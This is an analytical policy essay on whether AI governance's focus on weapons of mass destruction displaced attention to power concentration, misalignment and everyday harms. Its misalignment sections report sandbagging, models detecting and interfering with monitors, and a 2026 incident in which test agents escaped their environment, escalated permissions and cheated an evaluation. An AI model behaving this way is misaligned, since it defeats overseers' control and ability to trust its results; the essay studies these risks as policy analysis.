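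The approved group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access program that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI would not name the companies. It said it would monitor how Astra performed with them and expand access through a program called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI said it chose this order of access to equip trusted defenders "before attackers deploy offensive AI capabilities at scale", according to ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*.

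This closely follows Forethought's advice to give cyber abilities to the defenders of critical systems first. A government and several companies had access, so it was not exclusive to one institution. But oversight fell short of Forethought's recommendation that several parties monitor defensive use, so that a tester cannot secretly exploit a flaw instead of repairing it. OpenAI described only its own monitoring. Because the companies are unnamed, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI favored its partners or excluded rivals.

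OpenAI also has a commercial interest in who gets access. Fortune reports that the company regards sales for cyber defense as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI itself reviews the companies that apply to its Daybreak partner program and build products on its cyber models. It may still choose responsibly, since a tester who misused Astra would badly harm its business. In a fairer system, OpenAI would publish the criteria for approval, let rejected applicants appeal and give an outside body access to the usage records.

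This policy may give OpenAI power, but the company's stated reason for it was cyber risk rather than weapons of mass destruction. Axios adds that OpenAI designed its safety work partly to stop Astra from taking unauthorized actions on its own, which is a concern about loss of control. At most, the weapons frame helped make it normal to test models for dangerous capabilities and restrict those that have them. OpenAI might have adopted the same policy anyway because of Astra's abilities.

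Much of the concentration in AI also has ordinary economic causes. Training a frontier model is expensive, and Ali notes in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud market, which supplies the computing power. Exclusive agreements between these companies and AI developers can shut out competitors even without any safety rule. Ali proposes remedies from railroad and utility regulation, such as requiring the cloud companies to serve customers on equal terms or to split up their businesses.

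### Research and policy since 2025

Published work on AI and the concentration of power appears to have grown while the weapons frame was still prominent. In April 2025, Forethought described some implications of very advanced AI as "understudied". Later that year, experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated concentration of power about as severe as weapons. In 2026, Leicht, the Federation of American Scientists, and Narayanan and Kapoor discussed concentration of power from different political starting points. These few publications don't measure the subject's funding or number of researchers, but they make it unlikely that the weapons frame suppressed research on it.

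The evidence from policy is harder to interpret, because concern about catastrophe produced some protections against concentrated power as well as some of the controls that critics fear. The federal interventions that Leicht describes moved control toward companies and security agencies in 2026. Some legislation could counter this. California's catastrophic-risk law, SB 53, contains the kind of whistleblower protection that both Forethought and Leicht recommend, because employees may be the first to notice an abuse of power. Leicht also supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would give independent evaluators a role, so that companies and intelligence agencies are not the only ones with expertise about dangerous models.

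Saeri's panel identified a difficulty with any such law. Across the risks it rated, the panel judged users and the public most vulnerable and assigned most responsibility to AI developers and governments. Developers and governments are also the most likely to gain from inaction on concentration of power.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses, which would place duties directly on the powerful. Regulators would not need to decide which models resemble weapons. Such a law could also cover systems that a company keeps for its own use, which rules on releasing weights or approving customers would miss. When Forethought wrote its report, companies had no duty to tell the public what these internal systems could do.

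## Misalignment

The systems that AI companies keep for their own use also worry researchers who study misalignment, in which an AI system pursues unintended aims. Some of these researchers make their own crowding-out claim, saying that talk of terrorists and pathogens took attention from the danger that people will lose control of AI. Critics such as Timnit Gebru wanted that danger to get less attention, so the two groups would use any attention they won back very differently.

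### Who makes the claim

Few safety researchers have argued in print that concern about weapons displaced concern about misalignment. Soares (2025) makes the argument most clearly in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. He complains that many people in AI policy share this fear but treat it as shameful and talk about smaller dangers instead. One thing he tells them not to say is that it would be "bad if AIs were used to enable terrorists to make bioweapons".

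Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest remark was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years. The discussion under *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* includes the argument that talking about a secondary danger uses up a chance to explain the main one and may leave the listener confused about what the speaker really fears.

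Soares's other example is SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the veto, a friend who helped write the bill thought a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares concluded instead that politicians had mistaken the bill for an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry, because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual safety reports. He concedes that the veto is consistent with both views. One commenter replied that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and that AI's growing abilities explain almost all of Washington's new openness to the subject.

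If Soares is right, misalignment lost attention before any official had to divide up time or money, because the people most worried about it kept quiet. Counting budgets or laws would not reveal that loss. But his evidence is a handful of private conversations, and the official at the dinner had come to fear superintelligence anyway, which partly undercuts his claim. The caution he criticizes also had some basis, since in the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about extinction persuaded the public least and messages about weapons did somewhat better.

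Others in the same circles make the opposite complaint. *Loss of alignment is not the high order bit for AI risk*, another LessWrong post, argues that people will deliberately cause meaningful harm with AI well before misaligned AI does. *AIxBio looks pretty bad*, a post on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, says that very few people work on worst-case biological risks. A comment in *Ajeya's quick takes*, on the same forum, says that "the vast bulk" of the movement's generalists in AI work on AI takeover and more mundane misuse. These are impressions, not head counts, but they give no sign that biosecurity drew many people away from the community that cares most about misalignment.

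### A villain and a test

The displacement argument can rest on a difference between weapons and misalignment rather than on lobbyists' embarrassment. A bioweapon attack has a human attacker, and a company can test whether its model would help that person. If it would, the model has crossed a threshold and the company must add safeguards. Specialists can run the test, and legislators can write the threshold into law. Researchers disagree about what would count as passing a test for misalignment, which involves no human attacker. An institution that wants results will therefore work on weapons first.

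The way researchers classify risks supports part of this argument. Chin describes CBRN risk as linear, meaning that harm follows directly from one attacker's use of a capable model, and traditional risk management suits such risks. Chin also points out that the common term "threat modeling" implies a threat actor, which some AI risks lack.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, explain why misalignment is harder to test for than misuse. To assess misuse, evaluators have to be better than likely attackers at getting dangerous help out of a model. That standard is difficult to meet, and they doubt that current evaluations meet it, but it is clear. Evaluators can also give themselves advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training.

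Evaluators can easily underestimate what a model can do. On one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of software flaws of a common type. With better supporting software, it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them when given several. Evaluators worried about misuse need to consider only the abilities that people can draw out of a model, but a misaligned system acting on its own might use abilities that nobody had managed to draw out.

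Evaluators would also have to find out what the system is inclined to do. A system that recognizes a test could deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Some evaluators set a honeypot, a situation in which the system seems able to cause harm unnoticed. Misbehavior there reveals misalignment, but evaluators can't tell whether a system that behaves well is safe or has recognized the trap. Barnett and Thiergart, who both worked at MIRI, write that researchers lack even a theoretical method for determining whether a system is truly aligned.

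This contrast is real but too small to support the displacement argument. A virology question has a known answer, but the question of whether a model can help someone build a weapon does not. Steph Guerra of RAND told the Financial Times, in an article that The Irish Times republished, that "you can't test biology end to end", because such a test would involve someone actually building a bioweapon. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, which evaluates models for biological risk, said that detecting a jump in biological ability would typically take slow and costly laboratory experiments, whereas a jump in hacking ability is easy to detect.

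Researchers have also become better at studying loss of control. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) presents what its researchers believe is the first framework for predicting it. They found that most frontier systems readily recognize monitoring, but only some go on to interfere with the monitor. Leading systems also differed little in hazardous knowledge, but their ability to act autonomously still varied, so a test of weapons knowledge is a poor guide to loss of control. The researchers validated the framework only in contained simulations, so nobody knows how well it would predict a real escape.

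If ease of measurement steered institutions toward weapons, that would be a different cause from the weapons frame. Misalignment research also competes for money and talent with research on making AI more capable, which receives orders of magnitude more funding than safety research, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). If alignment teams are short of people, the researchers they lack are more likely to be building better models than testing models for pathogen risks.

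### Whether misuse safeguards work against a misaligned system

Safety researchers also argue that safeguards against misuse do little to stop a system with aims of its own. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that a test just before public release would come too late, because a misaligned system could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's computers while employees were still training it or using it internally. Cars are crash-tested and toys are tested for choking hazards before sale because the main danger is to the customer. Testing AI models before release would likewise be enough if most of the danger came from malicious users or mass adoption.

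METR still thinks testing models before release is probably necessary, partly because it can stop weapons knowledge from spreading widely. It also wants companies to add earlier tests, internal monitoring and disclosure of what their unreleased models can do, policies it called "much more neglected" in January 2025. In May 2026, the newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* observed that virtually every AI bill in Congress still centered on evaluating models before public release.

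Some safeguards against misuse might make misalignment more dangerous. Suppose a company finishes a model that can automate AI research and withholds it from the public so that terrorists can't use it, but employees use the model to build its successor. If the first model is misaligned, it may pass its aims on to the second, and outside researchers who might have noticed the problem can't examine the model. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a note from the forecasting group AI Futures, therefore recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. It suggests that Anthropic should have released Claude Mythos soon after training it, because the risk of catastrophic misuse was low.

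The note is openly tentative. It says that a public release helps other companies speed up AI research, and that this may be the biggest drawback. It also says that once a model could help cause a catastrophe, delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term. The recommendation therefore works best for models that offer little uplift, and conflicts directly with the weapons frame once uplift is substantial.

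Defenders of the weapons frame reply that it led companies to build testing, security and reporting systems that work on misalignment also needs. Richard Ngo, who studied the question as a researcher at OpenAI, supports this on technical grounds in his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*. Monitoring a model's behavior takes much of the same infrastructure as monitoring its users. Detecting that a model secretly changes its aims under certain conditions resembles detecting a backdoor that a saboteur has planted. Testing whether one AI system can send another a message that makes it misbehave resembles studying jailbreaks, in which a human usually writes the message. Ngo would drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment and talk of "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately.

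How far the reply holds depends on the safeguard.

| Safeguard | Against a person seeking a weapon | Against a misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Withhold dangerous help | Do little if the system acts without a dangerous request |
| Checks on customers | Keep some attackers away | Have no effect inside the company |
| Security for model weights | Makes theft harder | Makes it harder for the system to copy itself out |
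| Monitoring | Reveals suspicious users | Reveals suspicious behavior, if it covers internal use |
| Tests before public release | Reveal help that attackers could get | Come too late for harm during training or internal use |

Security and monitoring carry over well to misalignment, but refusals and customer checks, among the most direct responses to the weapons frame, barely do. Companies might have built the shared measures anyway, since they have commercial reasons to protect their models from theft. The overlap shows that work on weapons need not come at the expense of work on misalignment, but it doesn't show that misalignment research needed the weapons frame.

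### What safety frameworks cover

Developers' safety frameworks allow a more direct test, because each one commits a company to dealing with particular risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one. It scored them on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, for how a company identifies, analyzes, treats and governs risk. A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion it did not mention and 100 percent if it met the highest possible standard. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent overall, Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

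Nine of the twelve companies monitored two to four kinds of risk, drawn mainly from CBRN weapons, cyber offense, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Microsoft, for example, tracks three capabilities: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. The companies differed more in how they handled loss of control.

| Company | Overall score | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
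| OpenAI | 33% | Separately tracks long-range autonomy, sandbagging, self-replication and the undermining of safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Covers automated AI research and instrumental reasoning, such as working out that evading oversight would serve a goal |
| Microsoft | 18% | Tracks advanced autonomy as a single capability |
| Cohere | 8% | Excludes autonomy and self-replication |

Most of the leading companies recognized loss of control as a risk, but their commitments to address it were weak. A company whose model could help a novice make a weapon can train the model to refuse and can filter its answers. For loss of control, Stelling and colleagues found that companies typically described open research questions, and the study called the safeguards "vastly underdeveloped". This could be a sign of neglect, but it could also be because nobody yet knew how to solve the problem.

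The companies' stated reasons support the claim that risks are less likely to be included when they are hard to measure. OpenAI's and Meta's published criteria for including a risk require that it be measurable. Cohere excluded autonomy because studies of it often lack mature methods and a clear account of how harm would occur, but it excluded radiological and nuclear weapons for the same reasons. A company focused on weapons of mass destruction would probably not have excluded half of CBRN, so Cohere's demand for better evidence better explains why it excluded autonomy.

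The assessment covers written commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice. The low scores also reflect a deliberately demanding benchmark. SaferAI, where the study's researchers worked, had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. None of this affects the list of risks each company chose to include.

Companies have since given misalignment more space. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most frameworks still focus on CBRN threats, cyber capabilities and autonomous behavior, but several developers added sections in 2025 on misalignment, self-replication and harmful manipulation. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues had scored. Only a minority of frameworks cover unlawful discrimination at scale.

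Misalignment thus gained ground in documents that usually omit bias. The European code of practice also includes loss of control on its compulsory list but not discrimination. One likely reason is that misalignment fits the method companies had already adopted for weapons, testing for a dangerous capability and responding when a model crosses a threshold. If so, the weapons frame helped bring misalignment into the frameworks, but it also encouraged companies to look for dangerous abilities when the harder question is what a system is inclined to do with them.

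### The agents of 2026

Politicians had taken up loss of control before any famous incident. In November 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, wrote on its page for *The Loss of Control Playbook* that the subject had rapidly become "a focal point" for legislators, regulators and industry leaders. For example, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act in the Senate. The playbook, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), is meant to give officials practical tools, because they had to act without a shared understanding of what loss of control means. The Korean AI safety institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while the American center concentrates on weapons and cybersecurity.

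The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a concrete case of misalignment. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment. They exploited a previously unknown flaw, gained wider permissions, moved from system to system and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. According to a headline in The Irish Times, 700 agents cooperated and used an unsanctioned message board.

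Both sides can find support in this episode. The attack took place inside OpenAI's own testing process, where METR had warned that checks before release would not help. But the test measured hacking ability, a main concern of misuse policy, so a method companies use to assess misuse both created the opportunity for unintended behavior and exposed it. CSIS, a Washington think tank, treats the case as a problem of both misalignment and dangerous capability. That seems right, because a weaker model with the same tendency to cheat would have stayed in its test environment.

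In September Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. OpenAI was responding to what the model itself might do, whereas it had limited GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions mainly because of what customers might do with them. Loss of control also came up in 2026 in senators' letters to the executive branch, Senate floor speeches and the House of Lords, according to Apollo Research.

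The attack also intensified concern about biology, where the leading companies were expanding their testing, according to the Financial Times article in The Irish Times. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety expected biology to soon cause the kind of alarm that Anthropic's Mythos had caused about hacking. He thought another disruption on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, or a large bioweapon incident, was possible within a year. Although the attack involved no pathogen, it strengthened the weapons frame as well as concern about misalignment. This suggests that the two concerns were not competing for a fixed amount of attention.

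The earlier neglect was real but narrower than Soares implies. Companies and legislators were discussing loss of control well before July 2026, but they neglected the oversight of systems during training and internal use. Congress was still neglecting it in May 2026, though this had begun to change elsewhere. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish frameworks that also cover internal use, as Stelling and colleagues point out. Attention to the subject might have grown sooner without the weapons frame, but nobody has shown that it would have. Since that attention grew while work on biological risk was also expanding, the frame is unlikely to have displaced much of it.

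The crowding-out complaint now extends to misalignment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) judges loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible on present evidence, but plausible enough to deserve sustained study. It warns that regulators who overestimate the danger may turn away from "more immediate and measurable harms".

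## Whether the frame widened support for oversight of frontier AI

Even if the weapons frame cost other harms some attention, the loss may have been worth it. Defenders of the frame say it won over people who would have ignored warnings about bias or rogue AI, and that the oversight they supported can deal with other dangers too. This defense has three premises:

1. The weapons frame persuaded people whom other arguments had not.
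2. Their support produced institutions or legal duties that would not otherwise exist.
3. Those institutions and duties reach harms beyond weapons.

If the frame persuaded nobody new, it has no benefit to weigh against any attention it took from other harms. If it produced oversight that deals only with weapons, it may have made everyone safer from engineered pandemics, but people worried about hiring bias or lost jobs gained nothing on those issues. Nobody can observe what oversight would exist if the White House had never seen the box of test tubes, so the claim that the frame widened support needs the same kinds of evidence as the claim that it crowded out other harms.

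### The fear of "woke AI"

By March 2024 some people in AI policy feared that conservatives would turn against the word "safety". A committee that advises the White House had just held a panel on what "AI safety" should include. In a Semafor article, *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Albergotti (2024) reported one attendee's worry that a broad definition would mix political subjects, such as content moderation, with nonpolitical ones, such as bioweapons, and that conservatives might then dismiss all of it as "woke AI". Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as Black shortly before.

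Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could kill everyone, wanted one name for preventing that and another for making sure banks' AI grants loans fairly. Albergotti agreed that the subjects should be separate. He asked readers to imagine the federal workplace safety agency also taking charge of discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions.

Alondra Nelson, who led work on the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that AI safety had always had a broad meaning and that the British government had tried to narrow it. She gave the examples of young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers, and said all three had some bipartisan support.

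Later events fit the attendee's worry fairly well. In 2025 NIST removed both "AI fairness" and "AI safety" from its research agreement, while CAISI kept biosecurity and chemical weapons among its tasks. After the change of government, officials kept work they could describe as security and dropped work on bias. But conservatives may tolerate an argument without being persuaded by it, and Albergotti mentions no Republican who came to support oversight because of bioweapons.

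### What Republicans already supported

Support for regulating AI among local American policymakers rose from 56 percent in 2022 to 74 percent in 2023. It rose faster among Republicans, from 43 to 68 percent, than among Democrats. The weapons frame spread during these months, but ChatGPT had also recently appeared, which gave every official a reason to think about AI. Local policymakers also backed measures unrelated to weapons: 80 percent wanted stricter data privacy rules, 76 percent wanted retraining for workers and 52 percent wanted audits for bias in AI hiring tools. These figures suggest that Nelson was right about most everyday harms and that bias, with only a bare majority, was the difficult case.

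Voters of both parties want regulation too. CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, found that 74 percent of Americans, including 77 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats, favored making companies tell the government, on request, how they trained AI that makes decisions, though a majority of respondents also found the argument about government overreach convincing. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In a Fox News poll, 77 percent of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

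We can't tell from such polls which argument persuaded people. In a June 2026 questionnaire, for example, the AI Policy Institute (2026) described government testing of AI models as a check on whether they help with cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and other dangerous uses. Someone who supported the tests might have been thinking of any of these.

The survey by Trippenbach and colleagues did compare arguments, and it gives the defense a little support. Messages about weapons reached Trump voters, though messages about jobs and children did better overall. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 95 percent of Republican voters were concerned about children seeing highly sexualized AI content. Common Sense Media campaigns for children's safety online and was using the poll to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Still, when nearly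 all Republican voters share that concern, the weapons frame can add few more of them.

A newer test suggests that warnings of catastrophe persuade best when they come last. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who recorded their reactions on a dial as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story in favor of safety guardrails worked with all four groups. It started with jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and privacy, then told how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes. Dial tests use small groups and can't give national percentages. Still, Engagious found that everyday harms prepared people to hear about catastrophe,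 which is the reverse of the order the defense assumes.

Votes in legislatures are stronger evidence than polls, because a legislator who votes for a bill takes some political risk. In September 2025, California's Senate passed SB 53, the catastrophic-risk law, by a final vote of 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, by 28 to 9. If the danger of weapons had won over legislators who were unmoved by arguments about workers, SB 53 should have received more than one extra vote. But Democrats dominate that Senate, so there were few votes to win, and both of SB 53's sponsors were Democrats.

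The Illinois frontier AI law, SB 315, has a stronger claim to bipartisan support. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) labels it a "Broadly Bipartisan Bill", and *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* gives the Senate vote as 52 to 5. Its sponsor, Senator Edly-Allen, spoke of "a preventable catastrophe". The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks* connects the bill to AI's growing role in critical infrastructure, cybersecurity and public safety. Preventing catastrophe evidently appealed to both parties in Illinois in 2026, but concern about cyberattacks may have persuaded them as much as concern about pathogens.

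The weapons frame may have mattered more to a small number of security officials, whose job was already to prevent attacks, than to voters or legislators. The demonstration with the test tubes reportedly impressed these officials. A message that polls badly nationwide can still succeed if it persuades the few people who draft an executive order.

### Federal testing under a hostile administration

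When the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, was relieved that the institute had survived. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, crediting "bipartisan support from lawmakers, industry groups, and the public". ARI had a reason to present the center as popular, because it was asking Congress to give the center more resources and authority. But the center survived under a president who had revoked the executive order that led to its creation.

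The best evidence for the second premise comes from NIST, where one administration, in a single year, dropped work on fairness but kept tests related to biological and chemical weapons. Neither general hostility to regulation nor a wish to save money explains the difference. The weapons frame let officials justify continued testing without sounding as if they shared Biden's politics.

They also had other reasons. The Commerce Department wanted the center to be industry's main point of contact in the government, which companies found useful regardless of their views on pathogens. The center would also evaluate foreign systems and study cybersecurity. MacKenzie adds that NIST had begun evaluating and monitoring frontier AI under the first Trump administration. If so, the work is older than the weapons frame, and Trump's officials could regard it as partly their own.

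Fear of pathogens was not enough to protect a program from this administration, since neither the rule on screened DNA nor the White House's biosecurity staff survived. The weapons frame probably helped a small testing center survive because companies, China policy and cybersecurity also gave officials reasons to keep it.

### How the state laws passed

Three states have gone further than the federal government by placing legal duties on frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois's SB 315 all do so. In two of these states, warnings about catastrophe persuaded the legislature before they persuaded the governor.

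In California, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and then asked a group of experts for recommendations, which became the basis for SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and describes its approach as very light-touch and reliant on transparency. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless she could replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, settled on a version that uses much of the Californian text but keeps several of New York's own provisions.

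Both governors knew about the danger of weapons when they rejected the stronger bills. They signed once legislators had made the duties lighter, so the lighter duties probably helped the laws pass at least as much as the weapons frame did.

Illinois went further with a law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits. Those states' laws may have made the Illinois law easier to pass, since companies already had to publish most of the same documents.

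European legislators agreed to oversee frontier developers without talking mainly about weapons, but it is uncertain whether an American legislature would have done so. The EU AI Act placed duties on developers of the most capable models in a law that also regulates hiring tools, and it defined systemic risk in general terms. All three American laws put CBRN weapons first in their definitions, although the coalition behind SB 53 was broader than the people who worry about pathogens. The California Legislature lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the source of the bill.

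### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The third premise is the easiest to test because the state laws define the harms they cover. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. The texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* confirm this.

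In all three, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- without meaningful human supervision, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
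- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere, which makes the idea of uplift part of the law. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The table applies the definition to some hypothetical cases.

| Event | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives a terrorist expert-level help with a pathogen that kills 60 people | Yes | The definition lists CBRN weapons |
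| A model attacks a power grid on its own and does $2 billion of damage | Yes | It lists unsupervised cyberattacks |
| A model escapes its developer's control and does the same damage | Yes | It lists evading control |
| A model used by thousands of employers ranks women below equally qualified men | No | It does not list discrimination |
| Companies replace 100,000 workers with a model | No | It does not list job loss |
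| A federal agency lawfully uses a model to watch citizens | No | It excludes lawful federal activity |

The third premise is therefore true for loss of control and false for discrimination, jobs and federal surveillance. New York's law even came to cover loss of control more fully during the negotiations. *RTFB*, a commentary on the original bill, quotes a definition that covers only harm caused by a CBRN weapon or by certain conduct of the model itself, with a minimum of 100 deaths or serious injuries. The Californian text lowered that minimum and added evading control as a separate route to harm.

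Officials may not hear about an incident even if the definition covers it. All three laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents". Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception greatly raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, as far as is known, and began inside a cybersecurity evaluation. A developer's lawyers could argue that the developer need not report a similar attack, although the exception for tests might not apply, because that evaluation was meant to measure hacking, not deception.

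Some duties are also useful against harms outside the definition. Developers must publish a model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, which could help a civil rights group show that an employer misused it. California's law also started work on CalCompute, a public cloud platform for AI research, which could slightly reduce researchers' dependence on the largest companies. Under the New York Legislature's text, the law's duties add to those in other laws, so a developer can't use it to escape discrimination law. Large developers pay the costs of the New York office that enforces the law, so the office is unlikely to have taken money from other state work on AI.

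Defenders can also hope that legislators will add other harms later. New York and Illinois require their agencies to recommend any changes the laws need, starting in 2028 and 2029, and those could include new kinds of harm. California asks its technology department for yearly advice on three definitions concerning which models and developers the law covers, but not on the definition of "catastrophic risk."

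A 2026 Senate text on GovInfo similarly begins its definition of an AI security risk with substantial help in developing or using CBRN or offensive cyber weapons, followed by disruption of critical infrastructure. In the text, "loss of operational control" refers to losing control of the infrastructure, not the AI.

### National security as an argument against rules

A more serious objection is that talk of national security has weakened oversight as often as it has supported it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing, for example, he said America would beat China through innovation, not "European-style regulations". That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation,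 which supporters said was necessary to avoid losing the race. If it had become law, it would have threatened both SB 53 and the workplace laws.

Companies used the same language more subtly. In its 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government to strengthen national security, and warned that a patchwork of rules could undermine American leadership. Google, in its own submission, called for a single national framework focused on national security that would override state laws on frontier models. On this view, security testing is a substitute for legal duties. CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers fit this approach well, so the survival of federal testing might even have made binding rules seem less necessary.

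But Abiri's examples mostly come from the national-security frame, and he uses the weapons frame to argue against deregulation. He thinks deregulation would remove the DNA screening, model evaluations and liability rules that keep bioweapons out of most people's reach. He also points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. A short lead is a poor reason to give up rules, and abilities that spread so fast will soon reach people outside the country that first developed them. Someone who accepts the weapons frame therefore has a reason to regulate American companies that someone who only wants to beat China lacks.

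The two frames are harder to separate in practice. In July 2023 Dario Amodei warned a Senate committee of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years. He also said that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. A senator could interpret that testimony as a case for testing models, building them faster, or both.

The moratorium did not become law, but there is little sign that the weapons frame defeated it. *The Artificial Politics of AI* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) reports surveys from June, September and November 2025 that found overwhelming opposition in both parties to overriding state AI laws. The institute's name suggests that its own concern is families, and Common Sense Media argued against the moratorium on behalf of children. *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, a later survey by the institute, found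 that voters agreed more strongly with statements on AI by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen.

### Who decides what is safe enough

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to the quality of the oversight. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that experts should measure a risk, but that in a democracy the public and its representatives should decide how much of it people should accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of ordinary life.

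No comparable limit exists for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies and "AI safety" organizations have used talk of an arms race and extinction to set their own limits, which are weaker than those that armed forces apply to other equipment. They also accuse the field of borrowing engineering terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" and using them without their original meaning. They worry most that armed forces will adopt unreliable AI because it passed tests that would not satisfy an aircraft or reactor engineer.

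This complaint is partly right about the state laws. Legislators decided how large a catastrophe has to be to count, but not how likely it may be before a developer must act. Each large developer defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, publishes them and then has to follow them. In New York, a company that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but a company that sets a careless threshold and keeps to it has complied. The exclusion for lawful federal activity also leaves out much of the military use that worries Khlaaf and Myers West.

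But only an existing standard can be weakened. Military equipment had demanding standards, so the charge is strong there. General-purpose models for civilians had almost none before 2023, and a public promise that a state can enforce is an improvement on a private one. It's also doubtful that companies were allowed to choose because of the weapons frame, since governors who wanted light rules would probably have preferred that arrangement for any harm.

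### Securitization before and after the incidents of 2026

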